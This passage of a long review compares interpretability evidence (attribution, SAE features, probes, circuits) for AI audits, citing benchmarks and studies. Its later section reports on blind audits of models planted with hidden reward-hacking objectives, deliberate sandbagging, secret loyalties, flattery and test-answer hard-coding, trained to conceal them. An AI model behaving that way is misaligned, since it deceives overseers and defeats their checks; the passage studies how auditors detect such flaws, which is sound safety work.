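J = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

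The average overlap was 0.56, below the 0.8 tentatively suggested as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits were less stable in the two models with a billion parameters than in the much smaller GPT-2. Changing the settings reduced the overlap more. In one comparison on the task of choosing a later year, a 10-connection circuit and a 28-connection circuit shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086, but reproduced the model's answers almost equally well.

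Better methods can reduce the part of the disagreement between analysts that is noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how the search scores connections, and the overlap between circuits from different resamples rose or stayed about the same. But they found that a model can use different circuits for differently worded prompts for the same task. For one grammar task in GPT-2, the sentence patterns fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Two analysts who chose patterns from different groups would therefore find different circuits even if neither made a mistake.

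### 15,840 ways to analyse one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the most direct test of whether two analysts would agree. Mahale asks what would happen if they filed their circuits as technical documentation under the EU AI Act. Using GPT-2 small and the IOI task, Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the method of switching parts off, the source of replacement values, the metric for judging the circuit, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, so that neither result could later look like a surprise.

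The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program, not a language model, then turned each circuit into the kind of statement that Annex IV might require. The main version of the statement covered which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the computation spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed).

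The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations, picked at random, give different statements. If N combinations produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The filing criterion uses π*, the share of combinations that produce the most common statement. Evidence is fit to file at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α. At a tolerance of 20%, the loosest Mahale considered, at least 80% of the combinations must produce the same statement.

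The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to early layers and a distributed computation, had a share of only 41.1%. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to late layers and a sparse computation. By the argument at the start of this section, a randomly chosen filing would have at most a 41% chance of being right. Even a much simpler statement for a person affected by a decision, with only two possible versions, flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

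A regulator might hope to solve this by fixing one of the choices, but no single choice accounts for most of the disagreement:

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| Way of switching parts off | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Circuit size has by far the largest effect, but it is a result of the analysis, not one of the seven choices. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 connections or 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model, and a program would be expected to describe circuits of such different sizes differently. Differences in size also exaggerate the study's most striking structural result, a median overlap of 4%. Nearly a quarter of the pairs compared a 10-connection circuit with one of at least 5,000, so their overlap couldn't exceed 0.2% even if the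 large circuit contained all of the small one.

The disagreement persists even when size is held constant. At every size up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. The average of 27.5% is lower only because the largest circuits all yielded the same statement. When Mahale also removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

The discovered circuits were clearly more stable than random sets of connections of the same size, which had an average flip rate of 42.3%. The circuits did better at each size up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random sets flipped less, but mainly because a large random set touches nearly every component and so gets the same description each time. Circuit discovery is therefore finding something real about the model, but not consistently enough to file as evidence.

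The study covers one small model, one task and one software library, and Mahale had not yet run a planned repeat on a second model at the time of writing. More than half of the combinations produced no statement, and one of the four metrics accounts for 52% of those that did. The grid also weights every combination equally, whereas real analysts tend to copy popular settings. Two analysts might therefore agree more often than these figures suggest, though partly out of habit.

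### Different circuits may do the same job

Two circuits can look different and still work in the same way, which would make much of the disagreement harmless. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must produce D when A B C appears again. They varied how common the words were and repeated each extraction three times with new prompts.

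Repeated extractions with equally common words overlapped by 0.39 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model. But the circuits were largely interchangeable. For example, connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words helped almost as much with common words. In all but the smallest model, a core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Every circuit also outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

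Mahale tested the same idea and got the opposite result. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether the model's task was done correctly in 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed hardly more often than their accuracy alone would produce. Kappa is a harsh measure for the best circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. For the weakest, which were right about half the time, the low kappa does indicate little agreement beyond chance.

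The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues used one search method with one threshold per model and changed only the prompts, on a task that most of the models had mastered. Mahale changed the method and kept many poor circuits. Analysts may therefore find different versions of one mechanism if they share a good protocol, but may not if they each choose their own. An auditor could accept that a shared core is enough to perform the task, but should be wary of a claim about where in the model the task happens if it is based on a single extraction.

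### Repeatability does not rise along the claimed order

The available figures use different measures and vary different things:

| Kind | What varied | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | – | Not measured |
| Attribution | Method | Median rank correlation below 0.5 |
| Features (Paulo and Belrose) | Seed | 30% and 42% of features shared |
| Features (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Seed | 75% reappear on average |
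| Circuits (Méloux and colleagues) | Sample of prompts | Mean overlap 0.56 |
| Circuits (Makou and colleagues) | Sample of prompts | Mean overlap 0.39 to 0.80 |
| Circuits (Mahale) | Seven choices of method and data | Median overlap 0.04 |

Attribution can't be included in a numerical comparison because a rank correlation can't be converted into an overlap. Features and circuits can be compared roughly. If two SAEs of equal size share a fraction s of their features, their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s), so 30% becomes 0.18 and 75% becomes 0.60. Circuits from fresh prompts fall in a similar range or somewhat higher. But features count as shared if they point in similar directions, while connections must match exactly. The feature comparison also changes the seed, while the circuit comparison changes the prompts, so the figures don't justify ranking either kind of evidence above the other.

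Attribution, features and circuits therefore have no established order of repeatability. Logging, the lowest of the four on the claimed scale, is probably the most repeatable, and nothing suggests that repeatability rises across the other three. It doesn't fall steadily either, since a circuit found with a careful shared protocol can be more repeatable than a feature from an SAE with poor settings.

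Whether two analysts produce the same evidence seems to depend more on how many choices they have to make than on the kind of evidence. A regulator could remove every choice by prescribing the method, the prompts and the seed, and all four kinds would then repeat almost perfectly. But if a slightly different setting would have located the behaviour in late layers instead of early ones, that agreement would hide how much the result depends on the setting. Under Mahale's protocol, developers avoid this by listing the settings that a competent analyst could defend and reporting how many lead to the same statement.

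## Controlled comparisons of the kinds of evidence on the same task

Repeatable evidence can be wrong, and even correct evidence can be useless for an auditor's task. To find out which kinds of evidence work best for a task, researchers test several methods on it and score them against a known answer. If the claimed order held, attribution would outperform a plain record of inputs and outputs, features would outperform attribution, and circuits would outperform features.

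### Locating circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods under common rules in two tracks. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding a single variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in a sum.

The circuit track uses four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name (the IOI task), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt is paired with a fixed second prompt, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. Values from the second prompt replace those of everything outside the circuit. Fixing the second prompt removes one of the choices that made circuit scores so unstable in Miller and colleagues' work.

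A circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model favours one prompt's correct answer over its partner's, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves just like the full network has f = 1. To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, the benchmark has it produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures the average distance from 1:

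CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections in the circuit, and a CMD (circuit-model distance) of 0 is perfect. By this formula, circuits with more than a tenth of the connections account for 90% of the score, although an auditor could hope to read only the small ones.

Attribution did best. The leading method uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one connection carried its value from the partner prompt, and averages the estimate over several steps between the two prompts. Its mean distance over the 11 combinations of model and task was 0.07, compared with 0.72 for random circuits. A simpler version with a single gradient step reached 0.08. A method that only measures similarity between what one component writes and what another reads, without estimating any effect, averaged 0.56.

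Mask optimisation gives each connection a value between off and on, then adjusts all the values together so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few connections as possible. On the three combinations small enough for it to run in the available memory, it was competitive with the best attribution method, scoring 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20 against 0.03, 0.03 and 0.14.

Mueller and colleagues trained a small additional model to contain a known circuit, then measured how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest (0.5 is chance). Gradient attribution on connections scored between 0.71 and 0.81, and mask optimisation scored 0.74. Replacing each connection in turn and measuring the exact effect scored 0.28, worse than random circuits at 0.44. The exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of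 removing many. Even so, gradient estimates of an intervention's effect identified the circuit better than exact measurements did, the opposite of what a ranking that puts causal evidence above gradients would suggest.

This result doesn't place attribution above circuits, because attribution was the tool and a circuit was the product.

### Locating a single variable

The second track starts from a guess about the steps a model takes, such as that it works out whether to carry a 1 when adding. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, and an analyst replaces the supposed "carry" part of its activations with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the analyst has found the right part, the answer should change from 42 to 32. A method's score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

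Some methods search the ordinary dimensions of the activations, some search SAE features, and some search principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each of these, a learned mask selects the units that seem to carry the variable. Distributed alignment search instead learns new directions from the swaps. The baseline copies the whole activation vector.

Averaging the published scores over the 16 combinations of model and variable in which SAEs took part gives:

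| Units | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Directions learned from the swaps | 71% |
| Ordinary dimensions | 63% |
| Principal components | 59% |
| SAE features | 57% |
| Whole vector | 50% |

SAE features beat ordinary dimensions in one of the 16 combinations, by one percentage point, tied in another and lost in the other 14. Ordinary dimensions have no labels and usually respond to many unrelated things, but training an SAE to get cleaner units gave no overall advantage on this task.

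Distributed alignment search's first place is less informative because the method trains on the quantity that the benchmark scores. The "known answer" is also partly a hypothesis. No method found the carried 1 in Gemma 2 at better than chance, and Mueller and colleagues accept that the model may not represent it at all. These are the benchmark's first results, from April 2025, and the ranking of individual methods may have changed since then, as new methods can be added to its public leaderboard.

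### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods could detect a concept from a model's activations and how well they could change the model's behaviour by altering those activations. It used 500 concepts and two layers each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs.

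For detection, each method that needed labels got 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. Some test texts were hard cases that used a word in a different sense from the one the concept requires. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations along the concept's direction. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

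| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to do both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients (attribution) | 0.426 | – |
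| Input times gradient (attribution) | 0.246 | – |

The probe ranks near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering. Across the nine methods tested on both, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only 0.33. One likely reason is that a probe can detect a concept along a direction that later layers don't use.

Word counts did nearly as well as the best internal methods without looking inside the model. They benefit from quirks of the machine-written test texts, as Wu and colleagues point out, but the probes might too. A log of the model's inputs may be enough to tell whether a text mentions a concept.

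Attribution came last, but its scores suggest a poor match between method and task. Scores below 0.5 are worse than guessing, and reversing the sign of the second attribution method would raise its score to about 0.75, so the scores carry some information about the concept but in the wrong direction. Gradient attribution came first at locating circuits and last at detecting concepts, so it has no single place in a ranking that covers both tasks.

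SAEs did poorly when their features were chosen by published label. Using the labelled texts to choose the most predictive feature for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The published labels had often led to the wrong feature even though the SAE had a useful one. But the new choices didn't improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Better labels narrow the gap

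In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that those labels made SAEs look worse on AxBench than they are. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a large share of the words in posts with the tag and inactive in other posts. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and used those features to steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

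With these labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of extra training that had scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and its scores also improved, probably because tags are simpler than the old labels. Removing the pipeline's filter for features with a strong effect on the output made only a modest difference. Labels based on correlation alone predicted what the features did under intervention better than the researchers had expected.

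The result shows that good steering features exist, but it is weaker evidence that an auditor could find one for a given concern. AxBench drew its concepts at random from the catalogue, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched a tag. If no feature closely matches "request for dangerous chemistry", their method cannot help. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature and present this as a change from AxBench. But AxBench also describes choosing the strength for each concept, so this tuning is unlikely to explain the gain.

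### Probes with and without SAE features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features without using the labels analysts give them, so those labels could not affect the results. They trained probes on SAE features and ordinary probes on raw activations for 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They expected SAE features to help most under difficult conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to fit noise.

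The study tested whether adding SAE probes to an analyst's toolkit improves results. For each task, the analyst tried every available method, kept the one that did best on validation data, and reported its performance on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, the analyst chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce (as few as two examples) or when one answer was much rarer than the other. A direct comparison also found no advantage for SAE probes when up to half the labels were flipped at random.

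SAE probes also did worse on eight tasks with changed inputs, such as text translated into French. A feature for "living room" separated English sentences almost perfectly (0.99), but its score fell to 0.64 in French because it didn't respond to the French phrase. An auditor who relied on an English feature for dangerous requests could miss the same requests in another language.

The choice of baseline explains much of the earlier enthusiasm. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers let SAE probes use the whole text but left the baselines with the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of the researchers write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing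 once they looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they wanted SAEs to win.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, compares this study with one by Gallifant and colleagues whose results favoured SAE features. It concludes that the findings need not contradict each other, because the two studies differ in how they combine tokens, which features they select, and what they use as a baseline. It also warns against attributing the whole difference in results to the treatment of tokens.

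Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test in 2025, on a question much closer to the refusal example. The task was to detect whether a user intends harm, including when a jailbreak disguises the request. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals.

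An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did noticeably worse, even on the training data. Probes on a few dozen features almost closed the gap on familiar prompts but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The SAE also lost some of the relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on its reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe on the original activations, compared with 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

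The team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say their probing results alone would not have justified this, but that other groups' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge also supported the decision. They don't call SAEs useless, and they can't tell whether the SAE failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no such single concept. In the second case, even a perfect SAE would not contain it.

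Artificial data can separate those two explanations because researchers decide which features exist. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), ordinary probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best SAE reached about 0.88. SAEs can therefore miss features known to be present. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that most designs recovered under a tenth of the true features.

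Measurement noise is unlikely to explain these large gaps between SAEs and ordinary probes, but it does make small differences between SAE designs hard to trust. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and concluded that two of them should not be used. The most reliable measure was a version of the probing test, but even it separated variants of the same SAE design poorly.

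Probes and SAEs sit on the same step of the claimed order, but the gap between them is wide. An assurance file entry labeled "feature-level evidence" would therefore leave out how the developer found the feature, which is the most important fact.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

SAEs' defenders mainly reply that these comparisons give every method the concept in advance. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) sort the published results by whether the concept is an input or an output of the task. Concepts are inputs when the task is to detect whether a text mentions dogs, to steer a model, or to make it forget something. They are outputs when the task is to find which concepts predict which headlines people click on, so nobody could train a probe for them beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues place the negative results in the first group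 and the positive ones, including studies of how a model plans a line of poetry, in the second.

They accept that SAEs lose on known concepts and explain why. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the original has an advantage. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions.

The distinction is sound, and the studies with negative results for SAEs provide some support for it. An SAE feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that all the questions in their data were harmless, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They then cleaned the data for every method, so the linear probe's near-perfect performance was partly due to the SAE.

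Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to conflict with the labels, and on inspection many of the labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the SAE feature matched the vote better than an ordinary probe did.

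But they also showed that simpler tools could make the same discoveries. The ordinary probe flagged similar mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, an SAE feature revealed that machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at what activated it most. The remaining advantage of SAEs is that they split a pattern into several parts, while a probe gives one direction that may mix them.

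Discovery is harder to score than detection because a fair test needs something hidden that the evaluators know about and the investigators don't. Auditing experiments with planted problems meet that condition. Until a discovery claim passes such a test, an auditor can reasonably use an SAE to suggest what to look for, then train a probe to detect it.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

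The best direct evidence for the claimed order comes from a study of forecasting failures, which is a different task from locating a variable or detecting a concept. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing how a model solves a task helps to predict when it will get the answer wrong, especially on inputs unlike those the analyst has studied.

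In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. The analyst proposes an algorithm. Here the model checks whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one.
2. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, the analyst finds the directions in its activations that carry the results of these checks.
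3. For a new prompt, the analyst copies the values along those directions into several of the earlier prompts.
4. If the answers to those prompts change as the algorithm implies, the model is probably using its usual method, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

The competing signals were the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own answer) and ordinary probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers tested all the signals on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, first with familiar prompts and then with ten kinds of change, such as typing errors, prices in lira instead of dollars, or names in another language. The changes shouldn't affect how the task is solved, but they made the model less accurate. On the name task, rewording the sentences cut its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

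Counterfactual simulation predicted mistakes best on eight of the ten changed tasks and raised the average score by about 14% over earlier methods. It scored 0.86 when prices were in lira, compared with 0.63 for both confidence and an ordinary probe. It scored 0.997 when names were in another language, compared with 0.77 for confidence.

A second comparison in the same data isolates the value of knowing the mechanism. The researchers trained identical probes in two places: at the last token of the prompt, a common default, and at the location they had already shown to carry the causal variable. Averaging their figures gives:

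| Signal | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first words of the answer | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the causal variable | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On familiar prompts, scores rise from outputs to ordinary probes to probes at the causal variable, roughly in the claimed order. On changed prompts, the ordinary probe does no better than the model's confidence, which an analyst can read from the output without access to the model's internals. Only the probe at the causal variable still does better. Many internal signals predict mistakes on the data an analyst has, but far fewer do so on other data.

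The advantage depends on how well researchers understand the task. It was greatest for names and prices, where they know the algorithm well. On familiar exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU benchmark), confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79, because the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format. Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect, controlling the answer almost perfectly, but predicted mistakes poorly on changed inputs, probably because the model computes them whether or not it then answers correctly.

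Huang and colleagues therefore give good evidence for testing features by intervention, but weaker evidence for circuits, because their method needs only a few variables and a sketch of the algorithm, not a full map of components and connections. The mistakes they predict are also wrong answers to short questions, whereas the third claim about the ranking concerns failures of whole systems. A good predictor of mistakes will reduce those failures only if someone runs it during use and acts on its warnings. The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so in real use, where mistakes are rarer, a larger share of the predictor's warnings would be false alarms.

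### Knowing where a fact is does not say where to edit it

An older result points the other way. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined the assumption that a fact in a model should be edited where the model stores it. Causal tracing was the leading way to find that place. It scrambles the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". It then restores the original activations one location at a time and records how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" returns. A large recovery suggests that the restored location stores the fact.

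The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, then edited each fact at different layers and measured how far the model adopted the new, false answer. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

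The numbers partly reflect how well the editing method worked. Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. If an edit works nearly everywhere, a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that the location is special, although many earlier studies had used such edits to confirm their findings.

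Hase and colleagues then looked for a version of the task in which tracing would help. Tracing and editing results were most closely linked when the editing problem was made to resemble tracing, with a scrambled subject and the true answer as the target. Even then, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addresses the reverse inference, from a successful edit back to a location. Later experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that localisation is still of some use, because the located variables did predict mistakes. The two findings are compatible. A fact may pass through many layers on its way to the output, so an editor could overwrite it at several of them, while only some of the activations along the way would show whether the model is using its normal method. An analyst could therefore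 correctly identify where the model handles dangerous requests and still not know the best place to strengthen its refusals.

### The comparisons side by side

| Task | Kinds compared | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a circuit (Mueller and colleagues) | Attribution, mask optimisation, similarity between components | Attribution, closely followed by mask optimisation | Mean distance 0.07, against 0.56 for similarity and 0.72 for random circuits |
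| Locating a variable (Mueller and colleagues) | Learned directions, ordinary dimensions, SAE features | Learned directions | 71%, 63% and 57% of swaps |
| Detecting a concept (Wu and colleagues) | Probes, SAE features, attribution, prompting, word counts | Difference of averages, level with probes | 0.94, against 0.93 for prompting, 0.91 for word counts, 0.70 for SAE features by label and 0.43 for attribution |
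| Steering (Wu and colleagues) | Prompting, trained directions, SAE features, probes | Prompting | 0.89, against 0.54, 0.17 and 0.10 |
| 113 classification tasks (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Probes on activations, probes on SAE features | Probes on activations | SAE features win 2.2% of tasks, or 8.7% when both sides read the whole text |
| Detecting harmful intent (Smith and colleagues) | Linear probe, probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts |
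| Recovering planted features (*SynthSAEBench*) | Probes, SAE features | Probes | 0.97 against 0.88 |
| Predicting mistakes on changed inputs (Huang and colleagues) | Confidence, ordinary probes, causal variables | Causal variables | Best on 8 of 10 tasks, average up about 14% |
| Choosing a layer to edit (Hase and colleagues) | Causal tracing, a fixed layer | A fixed layer | Tracing adds 0.1 points to the 94.7% of variation that the layer explains |

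The kinds of evidence do not rank in the same order across these tasks. Attribution is the best method on one task but far behind the others on another. Probes are among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, and simply instructing the model steers it better than any internal method. Deeper evidence is clearly better only for predicting mistakes on changed inputs, and even there the ordinary probe, the middle step of the proposed scale, does no better than the model's own confidence.

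Complete circuits, the top step of the claimed order, have also rarely been compared with other kinds of evidence. The methods in the circuit track all had to produce circuits, and none of the other studies compared a complete circuit with a probe or a heat map on the same task. Researchers could use the harmful-intent data to test whether a circuit for refusal predicts successful jailbreaks better than a linear probe does. Because the probe already scores 0.999 at detecting harmful intent, the circuit would have to show its value on a harder question, such as which disguised requests the model will answer.

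## Which evidence found the problems in audits and released models?

The auditor of a new model, unlike the user of a benchmark, has to work out what to look for. Researchers study this harder task with blind audits, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another searches for it without knowing what it is.

### Teams searching for a planted flaw

In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, four teams searched for a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Auditors can therefore find a hidden objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't show which kind of evidence led them to it. The same people also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

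*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Its auditors prompted the models and read transcripts, trained probes, and trained the models further. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the outcome as showing that black-box access (inputs and outputs only) was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is a problem for outside auditors because they generally get only black-box access before a release, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) points out.

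Black-box methods did even worse in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). The researchers had planted a secret loyalty in the model, which favoured one party, the principal, only under a certain condition. Auditors using five black-box techniques detected nothing, even after the researchers told them the condition. Detection rose modestly when the researchers instead named the principal.

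These results show where black-box methods fail, but they don't show that internal evidence would have succeeded. To compare the two, auditors need to search the same models with different tools.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models to test auditing tools. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the auditing because it could start each attempt with no memory of the answer. In each attempt, the agent chatted with a model, used one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

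| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Text | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with a helper model | Text | 51.6% |
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | Text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Text | 30.9% |
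| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the answers.

Honesty steering was one of five tools that used the model's internals. The others were SAE features, a second kind of steering, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the output), and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. How much the five helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

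| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating discreet answers | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Imitating discreet answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

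The four groups are the same size, so the average effect over all 56 models is close to zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this because it often made models report faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The other four tools average about 3 points above ordinary chat, still far below the best black-box tools.

SAE features helped little overall but clearly helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific legislation. In one version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. However, it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. None of the internal tools uncovered another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent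 found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by having the model write the user's next message, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The comparison is not entirely fair to internal evidence. The three best black-box tools were no better than chat until they had a helper model, so their lead is due to the helper as well as the type of access. SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles also read activations from 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in special circumstances. The agent also failed to follow up some good clues. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding test answers, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

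AuditBench is good evidence that giving an auditor internal evidence doesn't reliably help, but weaker evidence that the internal evidence contained nothing useful. The benchmark included neither attribution nor circuits, so it can't test the top step of the claimed order.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to see inside a model than a natural one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools that examine a model's internals on odd behaviours that models had picked up in ordinary training. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's parameters evidently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

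The researchers collected many such edits, only some of which changed a behaviour. They gave an AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, the agent could also query the model's activations with an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written description.

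None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for agents from three developers, and after another model had tuned the prompts and settings overnight. The tools changed the agent's answers, but misled it about as much as they helped. They usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The NLA's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

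Karvonen and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the contrast with planted flaws. Narrow training leaves a concept in the activations that the prompt gives no reason to expect, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

The agent was not allowed to intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against interventions, but it makes passive reading of activations look like poor value, since a full investigation by editing prompts cost only $1 to $2 per behaviour.

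### Internal evidence and release decisions

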